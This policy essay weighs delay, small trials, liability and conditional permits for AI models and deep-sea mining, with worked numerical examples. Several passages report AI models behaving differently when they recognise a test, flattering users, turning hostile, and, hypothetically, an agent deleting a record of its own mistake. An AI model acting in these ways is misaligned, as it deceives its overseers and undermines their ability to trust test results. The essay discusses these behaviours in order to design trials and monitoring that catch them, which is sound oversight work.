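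*Quasi-option value* is the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. The OECD explains that it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the regulator could undo its decision, it could act now and correct the mistake later, and if it had no way to learn, waiting would not improve its decision.

Suppose an AI system would yield benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, after which something better replaces it. There is a 20 per cent chance that the system is hazardous. If it is, releasing it this year or next would cause a single irreversible loss of 200. For simplicity, this example ignores interest.

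Permission now is worth 10 × 10 − 0.2 × 200 = 60. The net loss from a hazardous system is 100, so the B / (B + L) rule sets the highest acceptable probability of harm at 50 per cent and would approve the system.

Suppose the regulator waits a year for a study and learns from it whether the system is hazardous. If the system is harmless, the regulator permits it and gets nine years of benefits. If it is hazardous, the regulator refuses it and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 90 = 72, which is better than permission now. If the regulator learns nothing from the study and permits the system anyway, waiting is worth only 90 − 40 = 50.

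The quasi-option value is the difference in value between the two waits, 72 − 50 = 22. The year's delay costs 10, so the net gain from waiting is 12. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014), Traeger explains that "option value" in investment theory is this net figure. Someone who cites option value to argue for a delay may mean either number, and the larger one leaves out the cost of the delay.

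How much is lost by waiting depends on whether the benefits expire. In the example they do, because a better system will replace this one on schedule. A fully revealing study that takes n years is then worth 80 − 8n, so it beats permission now only if it takes less than two and a half years. The three years of surveys that the International Seabed Authority wants before a mining test would be too long. But nodules will still be on the seabed after the surveys. If a mine had the same benefits and losses, and the only loss from delay were 4 per cent interest a year, the regulator could wait about seven years for the study's result. The case for a long wait is much stronger for seabed mining than for an AI model, unless the metals lose their value during the wait.

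### How good the study has to be

Most studies fall somewhere between revealing everything and teaching nothing. Let q be the chance that the study catches a real hazard, and assume for now that it never raises a false alarm. If it misses the hazard, the regulator permits a system that brings 90 in benefits and a loss of 200. The value of waiting is:

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (1 − q) × (90 − 200) = 50 + 22q

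This exceeds 60 when q is greater than 10/22, or about 45 per cent, so a regulator that expects the study to catch only a third of real hazards should decide now.

False alarms quickly increase the share of real hazards the study must detect to justify the delay, because four out of five such systems are harmless. If the study wrongly classifies one harmless system in ten as hazardous, waiting loses another 7.2, and the required share rises to about 78 per cent.

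Some tests of AI systems probably fall short of this. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning language models to sound warmer made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet the models scored about as well as before on standard tests. A regulator that waited a year for the results of those tests would have learned almost nothing about this harm. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

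A weaker study can justify a shorter wait. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. In the example, a three-month wait carries a penalty of 2.5 and is worthwhile if someone does the study and it catches at least about 12 per cent of real hazards, which is a low threshold.

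Delay can also lead to deaths. If the units in the example are lives, waiting a year to permit a harmless system loses ten lives it would have saved, an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8 lives. Refusing a hazardous system prevents 200 deaths but gives up the 100 lives it would have saved. The net gain is 100 lives, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Waiting therefore saves more lives in expectation, but only because the study works. If the study were useless, the regulator would have given up ten lives without learning anything useful.

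A rival may also release an equally hazardous system during the wait. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure on both companies and countries. Once the loss has happened, the regulator may as well permit the system, so a fully revealing study is then worth 50 instead of 72. Waiting is still the better choice unless the chance of a rival release is above about 55 per cent.

### Adopting a technology slowly

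Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, sectors that have switched start suffering damage, and some of them can't switch back.

Three quantities determine the risk of switching. μ is the probability that a disaster will happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that a sector gets stuck. A sector should switch when its gain this year exceeds μ × λ × η times the total cost of being stuck. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), and switching becomes worthwhile for more sectors, starting with those where the damage would be small.

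In their illustration, the chance of disaster starts at 20 per cent. They doubled the 10 per cent median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts to allow for lesser harms. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that have switched cannot return to the old technology. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one.

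Faster growth in a new technology can justify slower adoption. If the technology grows at 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Another is that faster growth makes the distant future matter more, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. When the possible damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

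The long delays depend heavily on how far the discount rate, which is 4 per cent, exceeds the growth rate. In a sector where the damage would be three times output, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula puts the loss from getting stuck at the start at about 190 years of current output if the technology grows at 2.6 per cent, and about 1,050 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The loss rises because the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2. Nobody knows either rate that precisely fifty years ahead, so "60 years" isn't a usable estimate of how long a regulator should hold back AI. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress how uncertain the values are and ask readers to interpret the conclusions with caution.

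The case for gradual adoption is more robust than the dates. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from a tool that spreads disinformation, so the sector where the damage is greatest could be among the first to adopt it. A uniform tax across sectors slows adoption but can't correct the order. A regulator can correct it by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until better evidence is available, while allowing it in others. This supports granting permits for particular uses.

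### Learning by using the system

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. They make this assumption for simplicity, and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024) calls this kind of learning "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and examines what happens if people can learn only by using AI.

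His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit b in each, and with probability μ it also does damage d, which is greater than b. The more people use a harmful system in the first period, the more likely the regulator is to find out, and if everyone uses it the regulator finds out for certain. If the regulator can withdraw the system at no cost, immediate full use is worthwhile when:

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

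The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the second-period benefit if the system proves harmless, where δ is the weight given to the future. Because of this last term, a regulator may accept an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the system is harmful.

The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the loss of 200 comes as 20 a year and stops when the regulator withdraws the system, and that a year of use reveals the harm. Permission now is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (10 − 20) = 78, more than the 72 from waiting for a study. A harmless system offers so much gain that the regulator should allow a year's use even if it thinks the system is 90 per cent likely to be harmful.

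Gans compares each case with that of a regulator who expects to learn nothing. He calls a regulator who would permit the system without further evidence an "optimist" and one who would refuse it a "pessimist".

| How the regulator learns | Withdrawal possible | Withdrawal impossible |
|---|---|---|
| By seeing the system in use | Adopt faster | Optimist slows down; pessimist may speed up |
| By laboratory study or the passage of time | No change | Optimist slows down; pessimist doesn't change |

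Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, states the result more boldly, saying that learning from use turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That is true when the regulator can withdraw the system, but otherwise, regardless of how it learns, an optimistic regulator should still hold back.

The right assumption depends on the harm. Developers can test whether a model knows how to culture a virus before anyone outside the company uses it, but they can't find out in a laboratory how schools will change once every pupil has the model. Gans uses education as an example of an area where harm can only be assessed through real use, since AI might discourage students at first but help them learn later. Acemoglu and Lensman use it as an example of an area where a technology may be impossible to roll back. If both points are right, schools are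 an especially hard case, because deploying AI there is the only way to learn about the harm and may also make it permanent.

Gans also assumes that widespread use will reveal the harm, but this is doubtful when the baseline is missing. If the system causes 20 a year in damage and nobody can distinguish this from ordinary mistakes, it stays in use for all ten years. Permitting it now is then worth 60 again, not 78. If the regulator instead spends a year measuring the baseline, then permits the system and notices any harm after a year of use, the expected value is 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 10 = 70. The delay is worthwhile even though the harm is reversible, but starting on the baseline earlier would avoid the delay.

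Gans worries that the prospect of regulation will also discourage useful work. He cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. That figure doesn't measure how many good implants patients missed out on, but a regulator that counts only the year's delay will underestimate the loss if developers abandon projects altogether.

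### Trying the system on a small scale

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, Project Syndicate) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. This option changes the comparison between delay and permission. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about irreversible development need modifying when partial development is possible.

In the example with a single irreversible loss of 200, the regulator could allow 1 per cent of the planned use for a year. A trial that small would often be uninformative, but we assume here that it reveals whether the system is hazardous. The trial brings 0.1 in benefits. If harm is proportional to scale, a hazardous system does only 1 per cent of the damage, or 2, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The trial is therefore worth 72 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 71.7.

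Any release could trigger the whole loss, for example if one user copies the model and publishes it, or if a single escape is enough to cause the disaster. Withdrawing the system afterward would not undo the loss, so the regulator might as well keep it in use. In that case, the trial is worth only 0.1 + 90 − 40 = 50.1.

| Choice | Result if harmless | Result if hazardous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
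| Permit now | 100 | −100 | 60 |
| Wait for a study that reveals the truth | 90 | 0 | 72 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then permit | 90 | −110 | 50 |
| 1% trial, harm grows with scale | 90.1 | −1.9 | 71.7 |
| 1% trial, any release triggers the whole loss | 90.1 | −109.9 | 50.1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because a trial exposes people to some harm, it only makes sense if it teaches more than a laboratory study would. Suppose the laboratory study would catch 80 per cent of real hazards, which makes it worth 67.6. The trial is better if the chance that a hazardous system would do its full damage however few people used it is below about 19 per cent. Before approving a trial, a regulator should therefore ask how the worst harm would spread as well as how many users will take part.

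### Testing and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume that people learn from use, but add disagreement between the developer and the regulator. The developer can release a model to everyone or test it on a limited number of users first. The chance of learning something rises with the number of testers, but each additional tester adds less. For example, a test on 1 per cent of the users needed for certainty might have a 10 per cent chance of giving an answer.

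If the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, making the developer pay for any damage is enough to get it to run the right test. But a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay less. In the running example, a developer that puts the chance of the loss at 2 per cent would value immediate release at 96 and waiting a year to learn the truth at 88.2. It would release the system now, even if it captured all the benefits and expected to pay for all the damage.

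A tax before release could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. A developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. If the developer can pay at most 50, it makes a profit of 50 by releasing the system even when it knows the loss of 200 will follow.

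Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a permit rule. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, it limits the developer to a test and uses the results to decide whether to approve the model or withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, but it does need good judgement. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator is too fearful, it may limit a model to a test when it should be fully released.

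This rule and Arrow and Fisher's reasoning lead to different recommendations in the running example. When release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues would permit the system now, because the expected value of 60 is positive. They don't allow for a study that could reveal the hazard without a release, whereas Arrow and Fisher, like Acemoglu and Lensman, assume that people can learn while they wait. A regulator choosing between these recommendations should ask what it could learn in a year if nobody used the system. If it could learn almost nothing, there is little case for waiting.

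### Deciding without credible probabilities

The 20 per cent in the example is invented, and the figure in a real application may have little more evidence behind it. Sometimes a rough range is enough. Waiting for a fully revealing study is better than granting permission now whenever the chance of the loss is above about 9 per cent, so experts who put that chance at 15 and 40 per cent can agree to wait. But this threshold depends on the size of the loss, which may be just as uncertain. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 200, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent.

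A regulator can also compare its options across scenarios without estimating how likely each scenario is. Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster improvement. A permit that works out well in all four is easier to defend than one that depends on slow progress. Scenarios are misleading when people treat the middle ones as the most likely, or when someone with a stake in the decision chooses which to include. If the ranking of options changes between scenarios, the regulator still has to decide which scenarios matter more.

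Another approach is to choose the option with the best worst case. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, apply this to a regulator that can't tell how informative a developer's experiments will be. They look for the rule that guarantees the regulator the best outcome however the developer learns about its technology, and find that it can be as simple as a fixed tax on risky research plus a hard limit on experiments.

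However, a worst-case rule can be much too strict when applied to the harm itself. In the running example, the worst outcome of permission now is −100, while the worst outcome of waiting for a perfect study is 0. But if the study has even a tiny chance of missing the hazard, the worst outcome of waiting is −110, and the rule favours outright refusal. It would still favour refusal if the chance of the hazard were one in a million, because it ignores probability.

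Minimising regret takes missed benefits into account. *Regret* is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result the regulator could have achieved had it known the truth. Regret is 100 if the regulator permits a hazardous system now or refuses a harmless one. Waiting for a perfect study has a regret of at most 10, the loss from a year's delay. The rule therefore favours waiting, and the regulator does not need to estimate the chance of harm to apply it.

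It can still mislead, because the largest imaginable loss tends to decide the result. If someone claims that the system could do 2,000 in damage, permission now has a regret of 1,900 and even refusal looks much better, however far-fetched the claim. The result also depends on which options are listed. With the original loss of 200, permission and refusal tie at 100. If someone adds a redesigned version that would earn 5 in the hazardous case but be ruinously expensive otherwise, the regulator would never choose it, but it raises the regret of permission to 105 and breaks the tie in favour of refusal. A company or campaign group could exploit this by proposing options it expects no one to adopt.

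## Using limited trials to gather the missing evidence

Nobody can measure how deep-sea animals respond to a mining machine until one has run on the seabed where they live. A regulator that wants this evidence before it permits full-scale mining therefore has to permit a small trial. AI regulators face the same problem with harms that appear only in use, such as hospital staff no longer checking an AI agent's bookings after a few months without problems.

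The usual way to gather the missing evidence is a small trial. Keeping the trial small limits most kinds of harm, but it also has to produce the evidence the regulator needs. Seabed regulators have found that hard.

### Two mining tests on the Pacific seabed

In March 1979 the Ocean Minerals Company lowered a nine-metre-wide machine to the floor of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. It drove on two large screws for four days, raking up nodules and disturbing about 0.4 square kilometres. *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* (Jones, Arias and colleagues, 2025) compares the track in 2023 with photographs of the area from 1978 and with an undisturbed site two kilometres away.

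The track looked much as it had 44 years earlier, because only a few millimetres of sediment settle there in a thousand years. The researchers counted fewer than 0.1 large animals per square metre where the rake had passed, compared with 0.33 at the undisturbed site and 0.28 in the old photographs. Smaller animals living in the mud were almost as common near the track as elsewhere. But the researchers couldn't tell whether each mud sample came from the track itself or from ground up to ten metres away, so they may have understated the damage. Animals that live on nodules also seemed to be doing well, but 11 of the 13 samples still contained nodules, and a commercial machine would leave far fewer.

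Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) ran a much larger test in October 2022 with the engineering company Allseas. The prototype, which NORI (2022) put at one fifth of commercial scale, covered 80 kilometres of seabed and lifted more than 3,000 tonnes of nodules. For *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity* (2025), Stewart, Wiklund and colleagues sampled the mud three times in the two years before the test and again two months afterwards. They identified 788 species among 4,350 small animals, mostly worms and crustaceans. The table gives the average number of animals per square metre.

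| Site | Nov 2020 | May 2021 | Sept 2022 | Dec 2022, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test area | 332 | 249 | 168 | 106 in the tracks; 178 where sediment settled |
| Nearer comparison site | 313 | 274 | 215 | 234 |
| Farther comparison site | 222 | 271 | 170 | 225 |

Animal numbers in the test area had already halved before the machine arrived, probably because less food was sinking from the surface. Someone with only the 2020 survey as a baseline would have blamed mining for a 68 per cent fall. Stewart and colleagues measured from September 2022 and report a 37 per cent fall in the tracks. That figure may be too low, because numbers at the two comparison sites rose by an average of 37 per square metre over the same three months. If numbers in the test area would have risen by the same amount without mining, they would have reached 205 per square metre, and mining reduced them by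 about 48 per cent. Neither rise was statistically significant, however, so this correction could be wrong.

About 400 metres from the tracks, where sediment from the machine had settled, numbers had not fallen, though a few species had become more dominant. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the researchers had only five samples from there, and the samples varied so much that they could easily have missed a fall of a third.

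The National Oceanography Centre (2025) reports that a mining contractor paid for most of the study. The data are public, so critics can repeat the analysis.

### How the ISA approved the 2022 test

NORI filed its environmental impact statement in July 2021 without any biological data from the site. Experts convened by the Pew Charitable Trusts (2021) complained that NORI had collected many samples but done little analysis of them. They also doubted that its comparison area, 100 kilometres away, resembled the test site.

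NORI followed with a revised statement in March 2022. According to the Deep-Ocean Stewardship Initiative's *Intervention on the report of the Chair* (2022), NORI conceded that several of its samples were too small to support firm conclusions about the animals there, yet it predicted "no significant impacts" throughout. The initiative, a network of deep-sea scientists, wanted the ISA to reject the statement until NORI found a better comparison area. Its doubts about the area seem to have been justified, since Stewart and colleagues found the most distinctive community of any site there. However, they sampled the area only once and left it out of their statistics, relying on closer sites instead.

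The International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission asked NORI for a fuller monitoring plan in March and still found it lacking in July. According to the Authority, the gaps included the design and timing of surveys and the monitoring of noise and of sediment near the seabed. NORI replied on 1 August, and a Commission working group met the company online ten days later and was satisfied. The full Commission then used a *silence procedure*, under which a proposal passes unless a member objects in time. Members had from 30 August to 2 September to object, and none did.

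Singh and Guilhon (2022), in *A reflection of the EIA process for exploration activities*, argue that a silence procedure suits administrative matters better than a decision like this. They suspect that the Commission hurried because NORI had already made its arrangements for the test. ISA inspectors had already visited the mining ship in a Mexican port a month before the approval. The IUCN (2022), an international conservation body, objected that the ISA had not published the final statement. Singh and Guilhon also point out that the ISA's guidance includes no instruction for contractors to wait for approval before starting. They want the ISA's Council to make the decision, with explicit power to refuse.

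In its defence, the Commission did ask for more information, which it had not done for the three earlier statements of this kind. The International Seabed Authority's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission concludes its review* records that the Commission also commended NORI's baseline studies. The test produced the best evidence yet about a modern mining machine, so refusing it outright would have been a loss. Delaying it by a few months would have lost much less and would have let outsiders read the monitoring plan before the test began.

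The International Seabed Authority (ISA) supervised the test only lightly. On 12 October, seawater and sediment overflowed on the mining ship. The ISA's *Chronology of activities in 2021 to 2023* (2023) shows that the ISA heard about the spill 16 days later, in a conversation with Allseas, and received formal notice on 4 November. Its inspectors had visited the ships before the test and returned only after the mining ship was back in port. An outside expert and five reviewers later found no breach of the rules, and the ISA judged the spill harmless, but it had learned of the spill too late to have stopped a serious one.

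### Test mining and pilot mining

The ISA is now trying to write proper rules for trials. In July 2026 its Council discussed a two-stage plan, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. A company would have to carry out *test mining* at reduced scale during exploration, before applying to mine. *Pilot mining* would come after the company had its exploitation contract but before commercial production, to check that the full system works and to learn more about its cumulative effects.

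Many delegates accepted this sequence and thought the distinction clear, but they agreed much less on how it would work. One said that two separate tests would cost too much. Several wanted to exempt companies whose equipment had already been tested, while others replied that the same machine can have very different effects in different places. The draft doesn't define "low production capacity". Delegates also disagreed about whether the Council must approve the move from pilot mining to commercial production or whether the Commission's technical assessment is enough.

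Germany proposed that independent experts monitor at least the early phase of mining, and that instruments send data straight to the ISA where possible. Some delegations liked having a source other than the contractor, while others questioned what it would add or worried about duplication. The overflow suggests that independent monitoring could add a check on the contractor's data, since the ISA depended on NORI for its figures on how much water had spilled and how much sediment it held.

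### Driverless cars in California

California already permits autonomous vehicles in stages. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that a company must test its vehicles with a human safety driver before testing them without one. Under rules adopted in April 2026, most vehicles need 50,000 miles of testing for each level of driverless permission, and heavy trucks need 500,000, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that the rules also require safety cases, and that robotaxi companies still face separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

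Fifty thousand miles is enough to expose clumsy driving, but far too little to show how often a car kills someone.

The system's hardest test so far came in 2023. That August, the Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and General Motors' Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected because it had logged dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in its way. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet.

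On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed the department's account of a meeting about the crash, but it later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators.

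Testing with a safety driver would probably never have revealed this fault, because the driver would have kept the car still after the first impact. The fault appeared in the driverless stage, when the car harmed someone who had not agreed to take part. That stage also gave the department a reason to distrust the company, which no number of test miles could have done.

### Trials of AI models

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company try a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some protection from fines. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016. About 90 per cent of the first firms to finish testing moved towards a wider launch. This may mean that the regulator chose good firms or that it rarely stopped anyone.

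The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Companies often learn about the law in them. In Norway, the welfare agency used the data protection authority's sandbox to examine a model that would predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The agency learned that it could probably use such a model but lacked a clear legal basis for training one on past cases. An accuracy test would not have revealed this, but a regulator that wants to know how often the model misjudges people needs a trial that counts those errors.

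Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, come closer to a drug trial. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with models completed the core tasks no more often than those with only the internet. Those with models did somewhat better on some individual steps. In growing cells, for instance, 69 per cent succeeded with a model and 55 per cent without, a difference that could be chance. In 2025 researchers had given OpenAI's o3 model a written test on practical problems in virology, and it outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took questions in their own specialities. Someone who saw only that score could reasonably have concluded that o3 would turn beginners into capable virologists. Written tests could not have measured the gap the trial showed between answering questions and helping beginners do laboratory work.

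Restricted release is the loosest kind of trial. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected companies and software maintainers, to give them time to find and repair security flaws before attackers had a similar model. The release also tested whether Anthropic could control who used the model. Within weeks, the company was investigating a report that outsiders had gained access through a contractor's systems.

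OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 that June is harder to learn from, partly because the government's criteria were secret. The partners were also a poor sample of later users, since established companies seldom ask a model for help with fraud.

An earlier release revealed much more. In February 2023 Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group, and some users had far longer conversations than its testers had planned for. The chatbot became hostile or declared its love for them. Microsoft traced this behavior to sessions of 15 or more questions and limited each session to five. It could have found the problem before the release by running longer tests, but nobody had thought to do so.

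### Designing a trial

If a regulator wants to try the scheduling agent in a few hospitals, the size of the trial should depend on the question it has to answer. Detecting a doubling in the rate of double-bookings takes about 90,000 bookings when the staff's rate is known, so a trial with 5,000 would expose patients to the agent while the regulator learned very little. If the regulator thinks 90,000 bookings would be too dangerous, it should look for other evidence instead of running a smaller trial that can't answer the question. More careful measurement also helps. Stewart and colleagues recommend taking at least five and ideally ten mud samples for each site and date, and the extra samples don't require any extra mining.

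The trial should last long enough to cover normal variation in workload, including the summer holidays. It should also continue after the novelty wears off, because staff may check every booking in the first month and hardly any by the sixth. A short trial would only show how the agent performs while staff are unusually attentive. The AI Act limits real-world tests of high-risk systems outside sandboxes to six months, with one possible six-month extension. That is probably long enough to measure double-bookings but too short to find out whether schedulers lose their skills.

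The regulator could choose at random which hospitals get the agent first and compare them with those still waiting. If hospitals volunteer instead, the best-run ones may come forward, and evaluators could mistake the effects of good management for effects of the agent. The comparison hospitals must also be unaffected by the agent, just as sediment from mining must not reach an unmined comparison site. If their schedulers use a chatbot on their phones without reporting it, the trial will compare the agent with another AI system instead of with scheduling done without AI.

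A stopping rule sets out when to end the trial early. In the 90,000-booking trial, the regulator raises the alarm at 15 double-bookings. It can stop the trial at the fifteenth without causing more false alarms, because the count can't fall afterwards. On average, an agent that double-books twice as often as the staff would reach 15 after 75,000 bookings, and one that does so ten times as often would reach it after 15,000. Rules based on the rate so far need more care. If someone checks ten times whether the agent is significantly worse than the staff, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to nearly 20 per cent. Some events, such as the agent deleting a record of its own mistake, should stop the trial the first time they happen.

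None of this helps if the regulator hears about mistakes two weeks late. The hospital should send its logs to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so that the developer can't edit them first. Outside researchers should see them too, with patients' names removed. If the logs reveal how the product works, the developer has good reason to keep some technical details from competitors, but little reason to hide the number of double-bookings.

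Finally, the regulator should write down before the trial which result would block expansion. According to the ISA's published accounts of the 2022 approval, NORI was asked to report its results, but the accounts name no result that would count against a commercial mine. The regulator now has no agreed way to judge whether a 37 per cent fall in the tracks is acceptable, so opponents can cite the loss while supporters reply that it was confined to the tracks.

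The written rule also has to cover unclear results. If the agent makes 12 double-bookings where the staff would have made nine, it has not set off the alarm. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.3 times the staff's rate, so the agent may still be double-booking twice as often as the staff. Unless the regulator has said beforehand whether such a result means refusal or a longer trial, the hospital will probably treat it as a pass.

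### What trials miss

Even a well-designed trial will usually miss rare disasters, since 90,000 bookings are far too few to reveal something that happens once in ten million.

Slow effects are also easy to miss. Stewart and colleagues surveyed the seabed two months after the test and warn that animals under settled sediment may change more slowly than those in the tracks. Off Peru, researchers ploughed the seabed without removing any nodules, and the worm community was still less diverse seven years later. A six-month trial of AI in hospitals would similarly end before anyone could tell whether new schedulers had failed to learn the job.

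Some harms appear only when nearly everyone uses a system. One employer's screening software may reject a good applicant, who then finds work elsewhere. If every employer buys the same software, they may all reject that applicant, and a trial at a single firm would not show this.

A small trial can also make recovery look easier than it would be after commercial mining. In the 1979 tracks, Jones and colleagues found scraps of food that had collected in the deep furrows and attracted animals. They expect this effect to be much less noticeable in a commercial mine, where the same amount of food would be spread over far more furrows. Animals can also crawl into a narrow track from the untouched seabed beside it. A commercial operation might mine 400 square kilometres a year, a thousand times the area disturbed in 1979, so many animals would have to travel much farther to reach the mined area's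 interior.

Trials may also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. After the full release, people noticed that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The trial was large enough to detect the problem, but its main measures gave higher scores to answers that pleased people.

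Trials can also mislead because a system may behave well only while someone is testing it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it, which researchers discovered by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI systems can behave differently under test without anyone deliberately programming them to. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model's outputs sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios.

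A trial in a working hospital has an advantage here because the bookings are real and look real. The developer can still spoil it by telling the agent that it is in a pilot, or by adding temporary safeguards. The regulator should require the trial to use the same instructions and tools that customers will get. It could also compare the agent's conduct on tasks where monitoring is obvious and tasks where it is hidden. If the agent's conduct differs, good trial results are a poor guide to what will happen afterwards.

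### When a trial becomes full deployment

Trials often become normal use without anyone deciding that they should. NORI planned its 2022 test as "a pivotal component" of the assessment for its commercial application. It scheduled that assessment to reach the ISA by the third quarter of 2023, about a year after the test, but Stewart and colleagues did not publish their results from the test until December 2025. If NORI and the ISA had kept to the schedule, the ISA might have judged the application without those results.

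The ISA's plan for pilot mining carries a similar risk. By the pilot stage, the company would already have its contract and have paid for ships and machines. If the move to commercial production needs only a technical assessment, a disappointing pilot may lead to a few adjustments when it should lead to a refusal. Requiring a Council vote would make the decision visible, though some delegates see pilot mining as a scientific matter that politicians should stay out of. The Council could meet that objection by agreeing on the criteria before the pilot begins and leaving the Commission to apply them.

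Under the AI Act, trials can also be approved by default. If a company asks to test a high-risk system in real conditions and the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. This protects companies from slow officials, but an authority with too few staff will end up approving plans it has not had time to read, especially complicated ones, which take the longest to review.

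In the hospital, drift would probably begin with staffing. After the agent has run smoothly for three months, a manager moves two schedulers to other work and does not replace a third who retires. When the trial ends, nobody is left to do the job the old way. The regulator then has to choose between approving the agent and disrupting the hospital's work, so the double-booking figures have little effect on the decision.

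To prevent this, the regulator can make the trial permit expire on a fixed date, so the agent must stop unless the regulator publishes a decision to continue. The hospital would keep enough schedulers in practice to take over, and the developer could pay for them as part of the trial. An abrupt stop could itself harm patients if the agent was working well, so the data should reach the regulator some weeks before the permit expires. If the regulator needs longer, it can extend the trial at its existing size, but the hospital should not be able to add wards while it waits.

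## Granting a permit with conditions

A trial can go well and still leave the regulator with doubts about rare mistakes or slow effects. The regulator can then permit full use with conditions, and revise those conditions as results come in. This approach is called adaptive management. New Zealand's officials must consider it before they refuse a seabed mine for lack of information.

### What adaptive management needs

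In 2014 New Zealand's Supreme Court considered a permit for salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds. Opponents feared that nitrogen from the farms would harm the water. The permit let the company start with a limited amount of fish feed and add more only if monitoring showed that the water could tolerate it. The court accepted this approach, known as adaptive management, and said it requires good baseline information, monitoring with suitable indicators, thresholds that trigger a response before the damage becomes too severe, and effects that can be remedied before they become irreversible.

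Salmon farms suit this method unusually well because nitrogen is easy to measure and a farm that exceeds its limit can feed its fish less the next day.

A threshold is worthless if the monitoring can't detect a breach. Suppose a mining permit requires work to stop if animal numbers outside the mined area fall by a fifth. After the 2022 test in the Pacific, the researchers had so few samples from the sediment-covered area that they could easily have missed a fall of a third. With monitoring like that, neither the company nor anyone else might know for years that it was breaking its permit.

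Stopping also takes time, and the damage continues until it happens:

damage before the stop = damage per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to shut down)

The threshold for stopping an activity has to be below the worst damage the regulator will accept, by at least the amount of damage the activity could do before the regulator can stop it. The International Seabed Authority's Council ended its last session on 24 July 2026 and will next meet on 8 March 2027. If only a Council meeting could stop a mine, one that covered 400 square kilometres a year would dig up about 250 square kilometres between the two sessions.

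Delegates at the July session disagreed over who else should be able to stop a mine in an emergency. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, one wanted to give the Secretary-General this power, while others preferred a small rotating group of Council members who could act between sessions. Another would let a compliance committee issue temporary orders if the rules listed those orders in advance. They left the matter for further discussion.

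Developers can shut down an AI agent within minutes if it runs on their own computers, so most of the delay comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. But an agent works much faster than a person, so it can do a lot of harm during a delay of a few days.

### The ISA's draft thresholds

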